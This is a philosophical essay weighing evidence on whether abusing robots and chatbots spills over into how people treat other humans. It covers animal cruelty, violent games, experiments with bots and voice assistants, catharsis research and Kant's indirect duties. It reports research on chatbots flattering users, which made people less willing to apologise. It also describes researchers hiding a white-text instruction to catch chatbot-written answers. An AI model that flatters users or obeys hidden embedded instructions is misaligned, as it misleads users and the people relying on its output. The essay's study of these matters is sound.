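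Some researchers speak as though the effect on the treatment of humans were known. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a usage policy that lets Claude end conversations with people who repeatedly act cruelly towards it for no discernible purpose. Anthropic's reason was that its models might have moral status. Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth giving a different, Kantian reason, that abusing chatbots would be "brutalizing for our minds", but the article cites no data on how abusive users go on to treat people. Most of the evidence that philosophers have used concerns cruelty to animals and violent video games rather than abuse of chatbots.

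### Cruelty to animals

Flattery thinks violence towards animals is the best available comparison for violence towards lifelike robots, because both have bodies and react visibly when someone hurts them. He cites Gullone's 2014 work as significant support for a link between violence to animals and violence to people. Darling relied on the same link when she cited the American laws on reporting abuse. Hardly anyone disputes that the two kinds of violence often occur together, but people disagree about why.

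Sweeney objects that people who hurt both animals and people may have a general tendency to aggression. A hypothetical town of 1,000 people shows how much such a shared cause could explain. Suppose 100 of them have very little empathy. Half of these 100 hurt animals and half hurt people, with the two groups overlapping only by chance. Among the other 900, 2% hurt animals and 2% hurt people, again overlapping only by chance. About 37% of those who hurt animals would then also hurt people, compared with about 5% of everyone else. This correlation would exist even though cruelty to animals made nobody crueller to humans.

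Real towns may be different. In reply, Flattery accepts that a trait such as a lack of empathy probably explains some cases, but he finds it plausible that for at least some people, abusing animals helped shape their abuse of humans. He adds that where such a trait does lie behind both, continued abuse would probably entrench it. These suggestions are reasonable but aren't evidence, and the second already claims that abuse makes people worse, which is what the correlation was supposed to establish. Flattery admits that research has neither established that violence to animals causes violence to people nor ruled it out.

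Kant and Nozick disagreed about butchers, and the evidence on that question has the same problem. Some studies suggest that slaughterhouse workers are more aggressive towards people, contrary to what Johnson and Verdicchio assumed. But workers aren't assigned to slaughterhouses at random, and aggressive people may be more likely to take or keep such jobs.

The reporting laws make sense whether abusing animals makes people more likely to abuse humans or the same people just tend to do both. In either case, a vet who sees a beaten dog has reason to worry about the children in the same house. If the same people tend to abuse both robots and humans, a social worker might have reason to take note of a smashed robot. But forbidding people to smash robots would protect no one unless smashing them made people more likely to abuse humans.

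*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) reports that people who speak to robots with less restraint tend to be more antisocial in general. This may be because antisocial people are rude to robots as well as to humans, which would explain the association at least as well as the idea that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat humans. The paper also notes that abuse made up between about 10% and over 40% of what people said to artificial agents in earlier studies, which would make it too common to be a good warning sign of antisociality.

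*If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, a study of bullying and the use of conversational AI, acknowledges the same limitation. It measured everything at one time, so it cannot establish what causes what. Its discussion raises the possibility that abusing a chatbot is an easy way to rehearse aggression, particularly for people who already bully others. If so, the danger would be concentrated in a minority, whereas Flattery's first premise is about most people.

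### Violent video games

Games are in one respect a closer comparison to robots than animals are, because a player who tears out an opponent's organs in *Mortal Kombat* knows that nobody feels it, while someone who kicks a dog believes that the dog does. If players still became more violent, Sweeney's point about beliefs would be much weaker.

Research on the effects of violent games is mixed. In a 2020 resolution summarising several studies, the American Psychological Association associated playing violent games with more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and with less empathy and less helpful behaviour. Flattery quotes the resolution but also cites a 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson that found no such link. He grants that nobody has conclusively tied violent games to real-world violence, and says that findings on pornography and aggression are also mixed.

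Sweeney uses the example of video games to warn against trusting a plausible story. After a series of school shootings in the United States at the end of the twentieth century, newspapers and magazines published almost 200 articles claiming that shooting games made young people more inclined to real gun violence. Drawing on the sociologist Karen Sternheimer, Sweeney points out that many of the killers had felt alienated at school and been diagnosed with depression, which the coverage mostly played down. She thinks the evidence, if anything, points the other way. She cites a 2002 overview in which Durkin and Barber report that adolescents who play computer games, even very violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, like school better and use fewer drugs.

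Her own objection about animals also applies to the last step. Teenagers who play games may already have had easier lives, so a correlation between gaming and a happy adolescence doesn't show that games do good, just as a correlation between gaming and shootings wouldn't show that games cause killings. She can still conclude, more cautiously, that proof of harm has been hard to find, even though people once thought the harm too obvious to need it.

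Flattery gives three reasons not to infer too much from this. No review board would approve an experiment that had people play violent games for months and then gave them the means and opportunity to assault someone, so studies could easily have missed a real effect on violence. The link between violent games and milder aggression also makes a link with serious violence somewhat more likely. And because robots are physically present, people may respond to them more strongly than to figures on a screen.

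Researchers cannot ethically stage assaults, which excuses the lack of evidence about assault. But the first premise of the habits argument is only that people will treat humans *badly*, which they can do without hitting anyone. Researchers can ethically measure whether participants write a nastier letter, share less money or ignore someone who needs help, so ethical limits do not excuse a lack of evidence about rudeness or meanness.

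The effect of embodiment is harder to assess. A columnist in BBC Science Focus concedes that people often seem to keep games and life apart, and has played *Grand Theft Auto* without wanting to run anyone over in the car park at work. But people respond so readily to physical movement, the columnist adds, that they treat even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive. Sweeney accepts that kicking a robot is physically much like kicking a person, whereas pressing buttons is nothing like firing a gun. She borrows an example from the philosopher Marcus Schulzke: the best *Guitar Hero* players find a real guitar as hard to learn as anyone else does. Her doubt, as with the self-defence robot, is about the emotional barrier to hurting someone. Results from games might therefore underestimate the effects of robots, but they can't show by how much, or whether robots have any effect at all.

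### The carry-over hypothesis

Experiments in which people deal with a machine and then with a human address the question more directly. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), the Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano propose a theory of what such experiments should find. People use mental models called schemas to recognise what kind of thing they are dealing with and decide how to behave towards it. Guingrich and Graziano argue that a machine that seems to have a mind activates much the same schema as a person does, so whatever behaviour someone practises on the machine, good or bad, becomes more likely with people.

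They call this effect "practice" and contrast it with "relief", in which a man who shouts at his chatbot has less anger left for his wife. They think practice is much more likely, partly because of research on venting anger. Flattery's account doesn't predict when spillover should be strongest, but their theory predicts more spillover the more of a mind people perceive in the machine.

Guingrich and Graziano argue that people can treat a machine as having a mind without believing that it has one, so the theory can still predict spillover from today's robots even though hardly anyone believes they have minds. They cite a 2019 survey in which Banks introduced each of 469 people to one of four characters called Ray, three machines and one human. Banks asked directly whether Ray had a mind, and also used stories to test whether participants explained Ray's behaviour by what Ray thought or wanted.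 Participants did explain the humanlike machines' behaviour this way, but whether they did so was unrelated to their answers to the direct question. This supports Flattery's view that sincerely believing a robot has no mind may not determine how a person responds to it.

The evidence for carry-over itself is weaker. Guingrich and Graziano cite a finding that people who talk with the companion chatbot Replika gradually come to write as it does, but this concerns how they write to the chatbot. In a more relevant experiment, Velez and colleagues (2019) had 184 people play a video game with a partner and then decide how generous to be to a stranger. Participants who believed that a human partner had helped them were more generous to the stranger. Those who believed that a computer had helped them expected less in return from the stranger and gave less. That fits the idea that good treatment carries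 over mainly when people think they are dealing with a person. The result is awkward for the habits argument because people know that a robot is a machine.

### What happens after people deal with machines

Several larger experiments have since found effects on how people treat humans. The researchers varied different things, so some of the experiments provide stronger evidence about cruelty to robots than others.

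The simplest design varies only what people believe about their partner. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 1,261 people. Participants worked on a creative task with a partner and then rated the work of someone they believed was human. According to *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the partner was always the language model GPT-4, which Tey's team introduced to some people as an AI and to others as a human called Alex. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated the next person's work more harshly. In the second experiment, they did so even when they believed that person would never see the rating.

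The difference was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had worked with the "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison group thought they had been talking to a human, so the result could mean that AI makes people harsher or that human company makes them kinder.

Tey and colleagues also examined the conversations and found that people had been more demanding and less warm towards the supposed AI. The researchers assigned the label but did not tell anyone to be curt, so this curtness may not have caused the later harshness towards the person. The label may have caused both, just as low empathy may cause cruelty to both animals and people.

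*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments that varied whether the first partner was labeled a bot or a human and how that partner behaved. The 4,171 participants made 83,411 decisions about whether to cooperate. Those who believed their first partner was a bot cooperated less with it, and then less with a new human partner. Bots that refused to cooperate lowered later cooperation with humans, while bots that played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, raised it.

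In these experiments, interacting with machines thus affects how people treat humans in two ways. People treat a new partner as the previous one treated them, well or badly, and contact with any bot reduces their concern for others. Gu and colleagues report that people who had played with bots showed less empathy and were less inclined to take another's perspective, and that these changes statistically accounted for some of the fall in cooperation. Neither effect begins with a person being cruel. Participants could refuse to cooperate with the bot, but the researchers did not assign them to do so, and refusing to share winnings with a computer is much milder than beating a robot that whimpers.

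Other experiments test how people behave after an AI treats them unfairly. In *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*, Longoni (2025) describes four that she ran with Zhang and other colleagues, with 2,425 participants in total. An allocator, presented as either an AI or a human, gave each participant much less money or free time than it gave someone else. Participants could then punish a different human who had been unfair to a stranger. They were less willing to do so if an AI had treated them unfairly than if a human had. Longoni and her colleagues call this "AI-induced indifference" and suggest that it arises because people blame an AI less for what it does.

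"Indifference" may be the wrong word, because being cheated by a human makes people angry, and that anger may lead them to punish more in the next game than they otherwise would. People cheated by an AI might then look indifferent only by comparison. Harrell and Traeger also point out that nobody in these experiments dealt with a fair or neutral AI, so the results cannot separate the effect of unfairness from the effect of dealing with an AI at all. These participants were also victims, so anything they learned about treating others came from how the machine treated them.

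Flattery from a machine may also affect how people behave, even when they have done nothing unkind to it. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, an experiment published in *Science* found that people who took advice on a personal conflict from a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less likely to apologise. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) adds that they were less likely to try to make amends.

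Merely seeing a humanlike machine may lead people to treat other humans worse. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) summarises experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill, who study consumer psychology. People who saw robots dance or otherwise behave emotionally were more likely to support harsh working conditions, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing them in capsules. In another experiment, people who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less inclined to avoid companies known for mistreating their staff. Kim and McGill attribute this to assimilation, in which seeing human qualities in machines makes real people seem more machinelike. When the robots had abilities that no human has, participants saw real people as more human.

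These results suggest that lifelike machines can lower people's regard for each other, as supporters of the habits argument fear. But the participants had not mistreated any robots, and the damage came from how human the machines seemed. Protecting such robots from kicks would not prevent that damage, and legal protection could make it worse if it led people to think of the robots as even more human. The findings also concern opinions and shopping choices, which are only indirect evidence of how people treat their colleagues.

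Gu and colleagues combine much of this research into a theory they call "norm leakage". Older research held that people bring their manners to computers, saying please and taking turns as they would with a person. Gu and colleagues think people now also carry habits from chatbots back to humans. They argue that people learn that short commands work, because the chatbot complies whatever their tone, and that its flattery rewards them for being brusque. After enough repetition, they expect the same of humans. The paper reports no new experiment, and they acknowledge that most of the evidence is short-term, that some users may practise patience instead, and that messaging apps had already made people terse. The longest study they cite lasted four weeks and found that heavier users of AI socialised less with people, but it had no group that went without AI, and the reason may be that lonely people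 use chatbots more.

For the dispute about robots, this research is most useful for what it suggests about Sweeney's objection from beliefs. In the experiments by Tey and colleagues, people were less pleasant to the same language model when they believed it was an AI, but that belief did not confine the effect to the AI, since they went on to judge a supposed human more harshly. Harrell and Traeger's participants also cooperated less with people they knew were human. A clear line between persons and machines, of the kind Nozick described, does not by itself prevent spillover.

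That does help supporters of the habits argument, but the spillover they described comes from overriding pity, and nobody had to override pity to be brisk with GPT-4. If ordinary dealings with machines make people a little colder, a courteous accountant who consults a chatbot all day may be at more risk than someone who kicks a robot dog once a month, and a rule against abusing robots would not help the accountant.

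### Children and voice assistants

Levy's worry about children deserves separate treatment because children are still learning how to speak to people and may distinguish less clearly between people and machines. The main evidence comes from families who own voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues as suggesting that conversational techniques children practise with artificial agents do not appear to carry over into their general conversations with humans. Guingrich and Graziano cite the same study as evidence that the way children speak to a home assistant can carry over into how they speak to their parents and others. The two descriptions are compatible if children try a technique learned from a machine on their parents but not on people in general. That would be a form of spillover, but the children would also be making the kind of distinction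 that Nozick expected adults to make. Even clear spillover of conversational techniques would leave open whether abuse of robots carries over to humans.

Garg and Sengupta's 2020 study is more relevant to the worry that habits formed with robots carry over to humans. They followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks, interviewing them and analysing recordings of what they said to their voice assistants. They concluded that children who gave commands loudly developed an aggressive tone, which they often used unintentionally with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting when ignored because he thought that what worked on Google would also work on a parent.

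This is the only study here that followed people in their own homes for more than a year. The parent's explanation is quite specific, and a boy can learn that shouting gets results without becoming callous. But the study covered only 18 families and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the assistant caused the shouting. Small boys shouted at their parents before voice assistants existed, and a child who shouts at everyone will also shout at a smart speaker.

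*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, a review of common assumptions about AI assistants, concludes that it is unclear how people's behaviour towards assistants affects real-life interactions. It notes that critics often compare insulting an assistant with harassing customer service staff, which assumes that people do not really distinguish between the two.

### Blaming a chatbot

One recent experiment assigned people to be unpleasant to a machine and then measured how they treated a human. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, recruited 200 Americans who supervised other people at work. Each used ChatGPT to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to think through whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might lead to 200 job losses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to respond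 to ChatGPT's answers with anger, with blame (saying it should be ashamed), with praise (saying it should be proud), or neutrally.

Afterwards, participants imagined that a subordinate called Jamie had admitted to forgetting an important test on a new product. They had five minutes to write the reply they would send. To catch anyone who had a chatbot write their reply, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious" and threw out the 19 replies that contained it. After this and other exclusions, 151 emails remained. Two raters who did not know which instructions each writer had received scored the emails from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

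| What the raters scored | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Unfriendliness and hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Judging by the averages and spread of the scores, they were roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, about three times the effect that Tey and colleagues found. But most of the emails were mild, and replies from people who had just blamed ChatGPT averaged well below the midpoint of the hostility scale.

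This experiment is the best evidence so far that how someone treats a machine, not just whether they use one, can affect how they treat a human soon afterwards. Everyone used the same chatbot for the same tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who would be nasty to it, so the result can't be explained by some people being nasty to everyone.

But the comparison is between people who had blamed ChatGPT and people who had praised it. Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between the emails of people who had blamed it and those of people who had stayed neutral. Blaming may have made people harsher, or praising may have made them gentler. If it was the praise, the experiment supports encouraging people to be nice to machines more than stopping them from being nasty. The researchers also don't report that expressing anger, which most people would consider at least as abusive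 as blame, had any effect on the emails.

The email task also closely resembled what participants had just been doing. After spending several minutes telling ChatGPT that its work was shameful, they may have reused the same phrases in responding to Jamie's poor work, without having become harsher people. It would have been stronger evidence of a change in character if participants who had blamed ChatGPT were then less willing to help a stranger, or wrote a colder letter a week later.

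ChatGPT's behaviour may have contributed too. It improved its drafts significantly more for people who praised it than for those who stayed neutral, but not for those who blamed it. Better help may therefore have put the people who praised it in a better mood before they reached the email. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving everyone identical answers.

This experiment lacks the robot, the body and the signs of suffering that a test of the habits argument needs. A chatbot that accepts a scolding and produces another draft gives people little to pity, so the experiment hardly tests whether overriding pity weakens it. On Flattery's account, a whimpering robot should have a stronger effect. But the effect might be weaker if the whimpering made people feel guilty and they then made an extra effort to be nice to Jamie.

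The study was also too small to determine the effect of blame on its own. With fewer than forty emails per group on average, it could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. It would usually have missed an effect as small as the one Tey and colleagues found, so the lack of a significant difference between blame and neutrality does not show that blame is harmless. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would need about 270 people who abuse the machine and 270 who treat it neutrally. Harrell and Traeger recruited far more people than that, so a brief version of the missing experiment is feasible, at least with a chatbot. Running it with robots over weeks would cost much more.

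## What the argument would permit and forbid if applied consistently

Even if researchers ran the missing experiment and found that beating lifelike robots makes most people harsher towards humans, the habits argument could still lead to conclusions its supporters would not want. It may permit too much, because it treats abuse as wrong only for its effect on humans, and so gives no reason to stop when abuse has no effect or a good one. It may also forbid too much, because many things besides robots affect how people treat each other.

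### When no human is worse off

Nozick mentioned the last person on earth only in a parenthesis. Suppose she tortures a herd of cows. Spillover cannot explain why this would be wrong, because there are no other people left for her to mistreat. Most people still think it would be wrong, so they must have some other reason for objecting, presumably the cows' pain.

If the cows are robots, the case is a much weaker objection to the habits argument. Its supporters can accept that smashing robots on an empty planet is no worse than smashing plates. Some readers will still feel that something is wrong with a woman who spends her last years making machines whimper. Supporters cannot explain that feeling with the habits argument, but they need not share it.

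People whose characters are settled are a more ordinary and more awkward case. A nurse of sixty might hit her robot dog every evening and remain as patient with people as she has always been. A thug of sixty might do the same when he is already as brutal as he will ever be. Hitting the robot changes neither of them, so the argument gives neither a reason to stop. It seems odd to excuse the thug because nothing could make him worse. Flattery could reply that continued abuse would entrench the thug's brutality, and he may be right about most thugs, but not about one whose brutality is already fixed.

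These results follow from the structure of indirect duties, which Timmermann (2005) illustrates with a debt in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*. Someone who owes money and can repay it only by cheque has an indirect duty to write a cheque. If he also has cash, he may use that instead, because writing cheques has no value in itself. On Kant's account, treating animals decently is likewise only a means of looking after one's own moral capacities. By the same reasoning, a man who beats his robot does nothing wrong if he also answers calls for a crisis line and this undoes any damage the beatings did to those capacities.

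Timmermann concludes that if neglecting animals did not harm people's moral capacities, people would have no duty to treat them well. He thinks indirect duties are duties only "in a manner of speaking" and that they bring into Kant's ethics an element of consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right. Among the Kant scholars who disagree, he cites Onora O'Neill, who considers indirect duties real and binding on everyone capable of having duties, and Lara Denis, who calls them genuine and well grounded. But even a genuine duty can depend on circumstances, as the debtor's duty does.

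On Camenzind's reading of Kant's published works, people owe the duty to themselves, which partly avoids the problem. This version forbids torturing animals even if no third party would be worse off. The last person on earth would still owe the duty to herself, so she would have a reason to put down the hammer. The duty applies less clearly to the nurse, because her capacity for sympathy is unharmed. Applying this version to robots would also protect the person who does the hitting, whereas Anderson, Levy and Flattery want to protect the people she meets.

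Allen Wood pressed the point furthest, in his half of Wood and O'Neill's paired papers, *Kant on Duties Regarding Nonrational Nature* (1998). In a passage Timmermann quotes, Wood supposes that by some "quirk of human psychology" torturing animals made people kinder to each other, perhaps because they vented their aggression on helpless victims. Kant's argument would then apparently make it a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Timmermann replies that Kant seems to be right about how cruelty to animals actually affects people, but adds that this could have been otherwise.

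Both philosophers can concede this about animals because they have other reasons to protect them. Wood drops Kant's assumption that every duty is owed to some person, so he can defend duties regarding animals on the ground that they share some of the conditions of personhood. Timmermann gives animal pain direct moral weight and treats Kant's reasoning as secondary. If cruelty turned out to make people kinder, both would still have a reason to spare the puppy, but someone who relies on the habits argument alone would have no reason left to spare a robot.

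### A thousand people who beat robots

The argument's verdict on beating robots depends on how doing so affects people's violence toward others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people take up beating robots and 900 of them are unaffected. Each of the other 100 either becomes more violent and commits one extra assault a year, or becomes calmer and commits one fewer.

| Become more violent | Become calmer | Change in assaults a year | What the habits argument implies |
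|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 more | People ought not to beat robots |
| 50 | 50 | None | There is no reason either way |
| 40 | 60 | 20 fewer | People may beat robots, and perhaps should |

People hit the robots just as hard in every row of the table. Under this argument, if ten people react differently, there is no longer an objection to beating robots, and if another ten do, there is some reason to beat them.

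The last row includes "perhaps" because Flattery's moral premise is only that people should avoid what makes them more likely to treat humans badly. If beating robots makes people less likely to do so, the premise alone permits it but doesn't recommend it. Recommending it, as Wood does, requires the further premise that people ought to do what makes them less likely to treat humans badly. Someone whose whole aim is to protect humans would find that premise hard to reject.

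Counting assaults is also too crude, because it ignores how serious they are. If each of the 40 people in the last row put somebody in hospital, while each of the 60 only refrained from a shove, beating robots would do more harm than good after all. And if a psychologist could predict how each person would react, the argument would imply, in every row, that those who become violent should stop beating robots and those who become calmer should continue.

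It would also be hard to find out which row describes the real world. Suppose 1,000 similar people who left robots alone committed about 50 assaults in a year. By the usual statistical standard, a one-year study comparing the two groups would miss a true difference of 20 assaults about half the time.

A supporter can fairly answer that all reasoning from consequences works like this. Doctors recommend a vaccine because it prevents more illness than it causes, and they would stop if that changed, but nobody calls their advice unprincipled. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks beating a whimpering robot would be wrong in the last row too, and that person's objection to abuse was never based entirely on spillover.

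### Whether hitting things calms people down

Wood's suggestion that people might vent their aggression on a victim is a version of catharsis, the idea that people get rid of anger by acting it out. Sweeney thinks smashing robots might similarly be a safe way to let out aggression, or help people understand their aggressive feelings. Some people might just find it funny, as children do when they fling a video-game skateboarder at a wall. She warns that a ban could therefore deprive society of something beneficial.

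The best recent evidence lends little support to the idea of safe release. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants and separated activities that calm the body, such as meditation and deep breathing, from those that rouse it, such as jogging or hitting a punchbag. The table gives the average change in anger, hostility and aggression in standard deviations, with minus signs for reductions. The range is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the span of true averages that fit the data.

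| Activity | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Calming activities | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 |
| All rousing activities | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 |
| Aggressive activities, such as kickboxing or breaking things in a "rage room" | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.05 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 |

On average, then, attacking objects did not reliably make people less angry, but it didn't make them angrier either, which counts somewhat against the habits argument. Guingrich and Graziano relied partly on earlier research on venting when they predicted that abusing machines would work as practice for abusing people, and this review gives that prediction less support than they might have hoped.

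It does not refute them, however. The average for punching and kicking objects rests on only seven results, and Kjærvik and Bushman advise caution with averages based on fewer than ten. A punchbag does not cringe, so people don't have to override pity to hit it. Nearly all the results for activities that increase arousal came from participants' own reports, which may not show how they later treated other people.

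Individual results for rousing activities also varied widely, from a fall of 2.20 standard deviations to a rise of 3.10, and a little over half were falls. On average, students became angrier by 0.33 standard deviations, while other people became less angry by 0.18. Most of these activities were ordinary exercise, so the figures do not carry over to robots. But if beating robots had the same effects, the habits argument would forbid it for students and permit it for everyone else.

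People may believe in catharsis because lashing out can feel good. *Emotional Regulation of Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations* reports an experiment in which junior high school students whom researchers had strongly provoked felt better after taking their anger out on a target that had not caused it. Their better mood does not show that they became gentler, and a student who finds that lashing out makes him feel better has a reason to do it again.

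Getting rid of an object can sometimes reduce anger. Kanaya and Kawai (2024), in *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, gave people insulting comments on their writing, then had them write down what had provoked them and what they thought about it. Those who threw the sheet away or shredded it got over their anger, while those who kept it in a file did not. But shredding a sheet of paper is hardly an attack, and the result may have more to do with discarding the insult than with destroying an object.

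If beating robots did calm some people down, they would still have no *duty* to do it, probably for the same reason that the debtor in Timmermann's example need not write a cheque if he has cash. They could use another method, and calming activities such as meditation seem to work better. But they would be permitted to beat robots, and someone who dislikes meditation could choose to do so.

### Beer, boxing and teddy bears

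Flattery himself says that if his very general moral premise were enough to justify a ban, a consistent legislature would presumably have to ban drinking more than one or two alcoholic drinks, as well as stressful jobs such as policing. He agrees that this would go too far.

He replies that the argument is mainly about very lifelike robots, so it does not on its own give anyone a reason to ban "pilsners and police officers". This is true but does not fully answer the objection, because the objection combines the argument's moral premise with facts about beer. His better reply is that the same worry arises for indirect arguments in general and for many moral principles. "People ought to prevent suffering" would also justify absurd laws if nothing else mattered.

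The premise states only a prima facie duty, which other considerations can outweigh. Society needs police officers, and many people enjoy a drink without hurting anyone. There is usually less reason to hit a robot that whimpers, so a duty that permits drinking might still forbid robot abuse. But the strength of the duty depends on the risk of harm, and while few people doubt that alcohol makes some people violent, nobody has shown that abusing robots does. Supporters are weighing a small and uncertain risk against a small pleasure. That may be enough to guide a person's own conduct, but a legislature would need a stronger case.

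Boxing is a harder comparison, because the boxer hits a real person who feels it. If overriding pity wears it away, boxing should wear it away more than kicking a machine does. Sweeney discusses violent sports in response to a different argument, that abusing robots should be banned because it disturbs people who see it. She notes that millions of people watch televised boxing, with no restriction on children watching. She accepts that violence is essential to boxing and not to dealing with social robots, but thinks this doesn't affect whether spectators' distress justifies a ban.

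Using her comparison against the habits argument requires evidence that sport makes people worse, and there is little. Kjærvik and Bushman found that martial arts changed anger by an average of less than 0.01 standard deviations across 26 results, while ball sports reduced it. *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior* combines 12 studies of anger in 1,709 children and adolescents. Exercise programmes reduced their anger by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, although results varied widely between studies. None of this shows whether boxers lose their pity for people in pain. Still, the moral premise counts against boxing only if boxing makes people treat others worse, so critics who use this example rely on spillover as much as Flattery does.

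Sweeney suggests that violent sports and games may do good because nobody is harmed without consenting and because the violence stays within a restricted setting. Violence against robots that feel nothing meets the first condition, but it doesn't always meet the second. A man who kicks his household robot whenever dinner is late has no referee or bell to stop him, as a boxer does. Her comparison therefore supports a rage room stocked with old robots better than it supports everyday abuse at home.

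Sweeney says that society would not pass a law against decapitating teddy bears, and that it is not illegal for a parent to teach a child to destroy all the child's teddies in a series of sacrificial ceremonies, "but neither is it good parenting". Supporters of the habits argument can accept all of this. If the ceremonies taught the child to enjoy cruelty, that would be a reason against them whether or not it was a reason for a law.

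### Does anything single out robots?

Supporters would still have a stronger case if they could explain why robots deserve special attention, but Kant offers them little help. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he objected to wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature, such as crystals, because it weakens a person's disposition to love something without wanting to use it. Timmermann observes that Kant never mentions that there could be a duty not to destroy things people have made, and wonders whether Kant thought destroying them did people no psychological harm. If so, Kant's argument would cover crystals but not robots.

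Flattery points to two features of robots. They are physically present, unlike characters in a video game, and they set off involuntary reactions by seeming to feel. He contrasts these reactions with the way people choose to treat a Roomba as a pet, or treated rocks as pets in the 1970s. Neither feature alone sets robots apart, since dolls are also physically present and a character dying on a screen can make a player cry involuntarily.

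Requiring both a body and a reaction works better, because it excludes a plain teddy bear, which does not react when someone hits it, and a game character, which has no body. But it still includes a doll that cries when a child drops it and a medical dummy that groans while students practise on it. It also includes the actor playing Desdemona, a living person who struggles as Othello smothers her several nights a week, even though the actor playing Othello knows that she is not really suffering. If the two features together were dangerous, such roles would have been corrupting the actors who play them for centuries.

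One could exclude the actor by adding that he is performing a play, not indulging his temper. This condition is sensible, since it would also exclude the engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance. But it shifts attention from what a robot is like to why someone is hitting it, and a person can indulge his temper just as well on a doll or a printer. People's sympathies also extend beyond robots. The parents in Naggita's experiment were at least as ready to say that the actress had mistreated a disc-shaped speaker as a small humanoid robot.

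Supporters do not need a principle that covers only robots. Their argument is that abusing robots harms people's moral habits, so if abusing crying dolls has the same effect, they can object to that too. But they cannot assume that the effect is large for robots and negligible for dolls and game characters. They would have to measure it for each, and the mixed findings on violent games suggest that the results may not be clear.

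### Any chance of harm

Anderson's version doesn't require waiting for such measurements, because she holds that we must respect robots if there is *any* chance that failing to do so would make people treat each other worse. Flattery calls this a strong precautionary principle and thinks anyone who accepts it should apply it before lifelike robots become common.

Her wording concerns how people treat things, so it covers nearly everything a person might hit or insult, though not drinking or policing. In Kjærvik and Bushman's review, the range for punching or kicking an object extends to a slight increase in anger. Punchbags might therefore make people worse, so boxers would have to give them up. Nobody could burn an effigy, crash a test dummy into a wall or swear at a printer until researchers had ruled out every possible bad effect, which no study could do because even a very large one leaves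 some uncertainty.

The same standard also counts against respectful treatment. Some of the 1,000 imaginary people became calmer by beating robots, so a rule against it could make them more violent. Kim and McGill's experiments suggest that seeing human qualities in machines can lower people's regard for real humans, so treating robots respectfully could also make people treat each other worse. Anderson's wording covers only the dangers of disrespect, but if its purpose is to protect humans, she has no reason to ignore the dangers of respect. A rule that took account of every possible danger would forbid both hitting the robot and sparing it.

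On a gentler interpretation, any chance of harm creates only a prima facie duty, which people must weigh against everything else. This avoids the absurd results, but a tiny chance of harm then gives people only a very weak reason to leave robots alone. If there were one chance in a thousand that leaving robots alone would prevent 20 assaults a year, the expected benefit would be one assault prevented every 50 years, which almost any inconvenience would outweigh.

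Under a more moderate principle, people should take easy precautions against serious harms when there is credible evidence of a risk. Not kicking a robot is easy for most people, so they would not need much evidence. The experiment with ChatGPT and the emails to Jamie might provide a little, at least about verbal abuse. This principle gives a modest reason for restraint, but it depends on evidence, and Anderson's wording was meant to avoid that dependence.

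### The case for simple rules

Both objections assume that people can judge each case on its merits, which supporters could deny. Flattery observes that people don't have time to deliberate about every interaction that might matter morally, so they depend on trained responses to signs of feeling. He says this to explain why those responses are worth protecting, but it also suggests a defence of simple rules. A person who follows the rule "don't hurt things that act as if it hurts" will make fewer mistakes than one who tries to work out each time whether hurting this particular thing on this occasion will affect his character.

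The defence works well against the nurse with the settled character. She may be immune to becoming callous, but she cannot easily know that, and people who are becoming callous are poorly placed to notice it. Speed limits bind skilled drivers for a similar reason. Exempting everyone who felt sure of their own kindness would exempt many people who were wrong. So the nurse has a reason to follow the rule even if she would have been fine without it.

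The case for following a general rule is weaker for the last person on earth. She may keep the rule out of habit, or in case other survivors turn up. But if she knows that nobody else is left, following it protects no one, and the reasons for preferring rules to case-by-case judgement no longer apply to her.

A simple rule is justified if following it generally turns out better than judging each case, so this reasoning can't support a ban on beating robots if beating them reduces assaults on average. In the last row of the table, beating robots prevents more assaults than it causes, and the simple rule with the best results would be to beat them. Anyone who wants to forbid the beating in that case needs a reason unrelated to assaults.

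A simple rule need not cover robots. "Don't hurt people or animals" is just as short as "don't hurt things that act as if they feel pain", and it draws a clear line between living things and machines, leaving people free to treat machines as they like. The broader rule needs exceptions for engineers, actors and medical students, and each one makes it less simple. Since brevity cannot decide between the two rules, supporters of the broader one still need evidence that people who follow the narrower one end up treating humans worse.

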